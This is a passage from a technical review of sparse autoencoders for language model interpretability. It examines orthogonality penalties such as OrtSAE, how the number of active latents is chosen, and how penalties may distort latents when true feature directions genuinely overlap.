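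*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) uses orthogonality to set the number of active latents separately for each input. Its method adds latents until the code's norm matches the activation's, which is the right stopping point if the active directions are orthogonal and reconstruct the input fully. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the resulting SAEs seem to have far more active latents than researchers usually consider practical.

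Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with 25 to 130 active latents, and Miller and colleagues used 20. If the right number for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B is about 200, all these SAEs had few enough that ordinary training would mix correlated features. Some of what the penalty corrects may therefore result from having too few active latents. Training OrtSAE and BatchTopK with 200 active latents would show how much of OrtSAE's advantage remains.

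### If the true directions overlap

The case for penalizing overlap depends on the network's own features being nearly orthogonal. But overlap can also reflect real relationships between features, as Costa and Tolooshams point out, and as it did for the months in Prieto and colleagues' networks.

A penalty could then produce the wrong latents. Suppose two true features have unit directions g₁ and g₂ with a cosine of 0.6, and each often occurs alone. The right dictionary has one latent for each. If a strong penalty keeps the first latent at g₁ and makes the second orthogonal to it, with direction e, then

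g₂ = 0.6g₁ + 0.8e

An input that contains only feature 2 now activates both latents, and the first wrongly indicates that feature 1 is present. The total activation is 1.4 instead of 1, so an L1 penalty discourages this solution. Which solution training favors depends on the relative weights of the penalties.

The outcome should also depend on how often a latent fires. OrtSAE's penalty gives every latent the same weight, while reconstruction error gives more weight to latents that fire often and strongly. The penalty is therefore most likely to push rare latents away from their correct directions.

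Overlap can also come from a feature with more than one dimension, such as the circle formed by the seven latents for the days of the week. Four latents spaced at right angles in the same plane would avoid the penalty and still reconstruct every day with at most two active at a time, but the days would no longer have their own latents.

Till anticipated part of this objection, warning that too strong a penalty could make it harder to discover true features that are somewhat aligned. Till suggests penalising close pairs severely and slight overlaps leniently, which OrtSAE's squared-maximum penalty roughly does. OrtSAE also performed about as well as other SAEs at detecting concepts and changing attributes, so there is no sign of widespread damage, although averages over many concepts could hide damage to small groups of related features.

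Other methods restrict overlap less broadly. Muchane and colleagues penalise the inner product between one latent's encoder vector and another's decoder direction, and apply the penalty only to their general latents. Two decoder directions can then overlap as long as the encoder separates them. Muchane and colleagues also found that the penalty greatly reduced the number of latents that never fire. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) chooses latents one at a time to explain what the previous ones left unexplained, which allows overlap across the dictionary as a whole.

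Sometimes the data cannot determine whether a penalty has found the right angle. If a specific feature occurs only with a general one, then by Peng and colleagues' argument, several dictionaries with different angles can give the same reconstructions. An overlap penalty selects a nearly orthogonal dictionary, but that choice results from the penalty and is not evidence about the language model. Interventions could provide such evidence, for instance by testing whether later layers respond to "starts with E" in the same way for "elephant" as for other words.

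Synthetic data with known features can test for distortion directly, but only if some of the features overlap for a reason. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the true features are random directions, which an optional step pushes further apart, so the data already fit the assumption behind an orthogonality penalty. Prieto and colleagues' networks, in which the directions for related words overlap, would be a harder test of whether an SAE trained with the penalty recovers those directions or makes them orthogonal.
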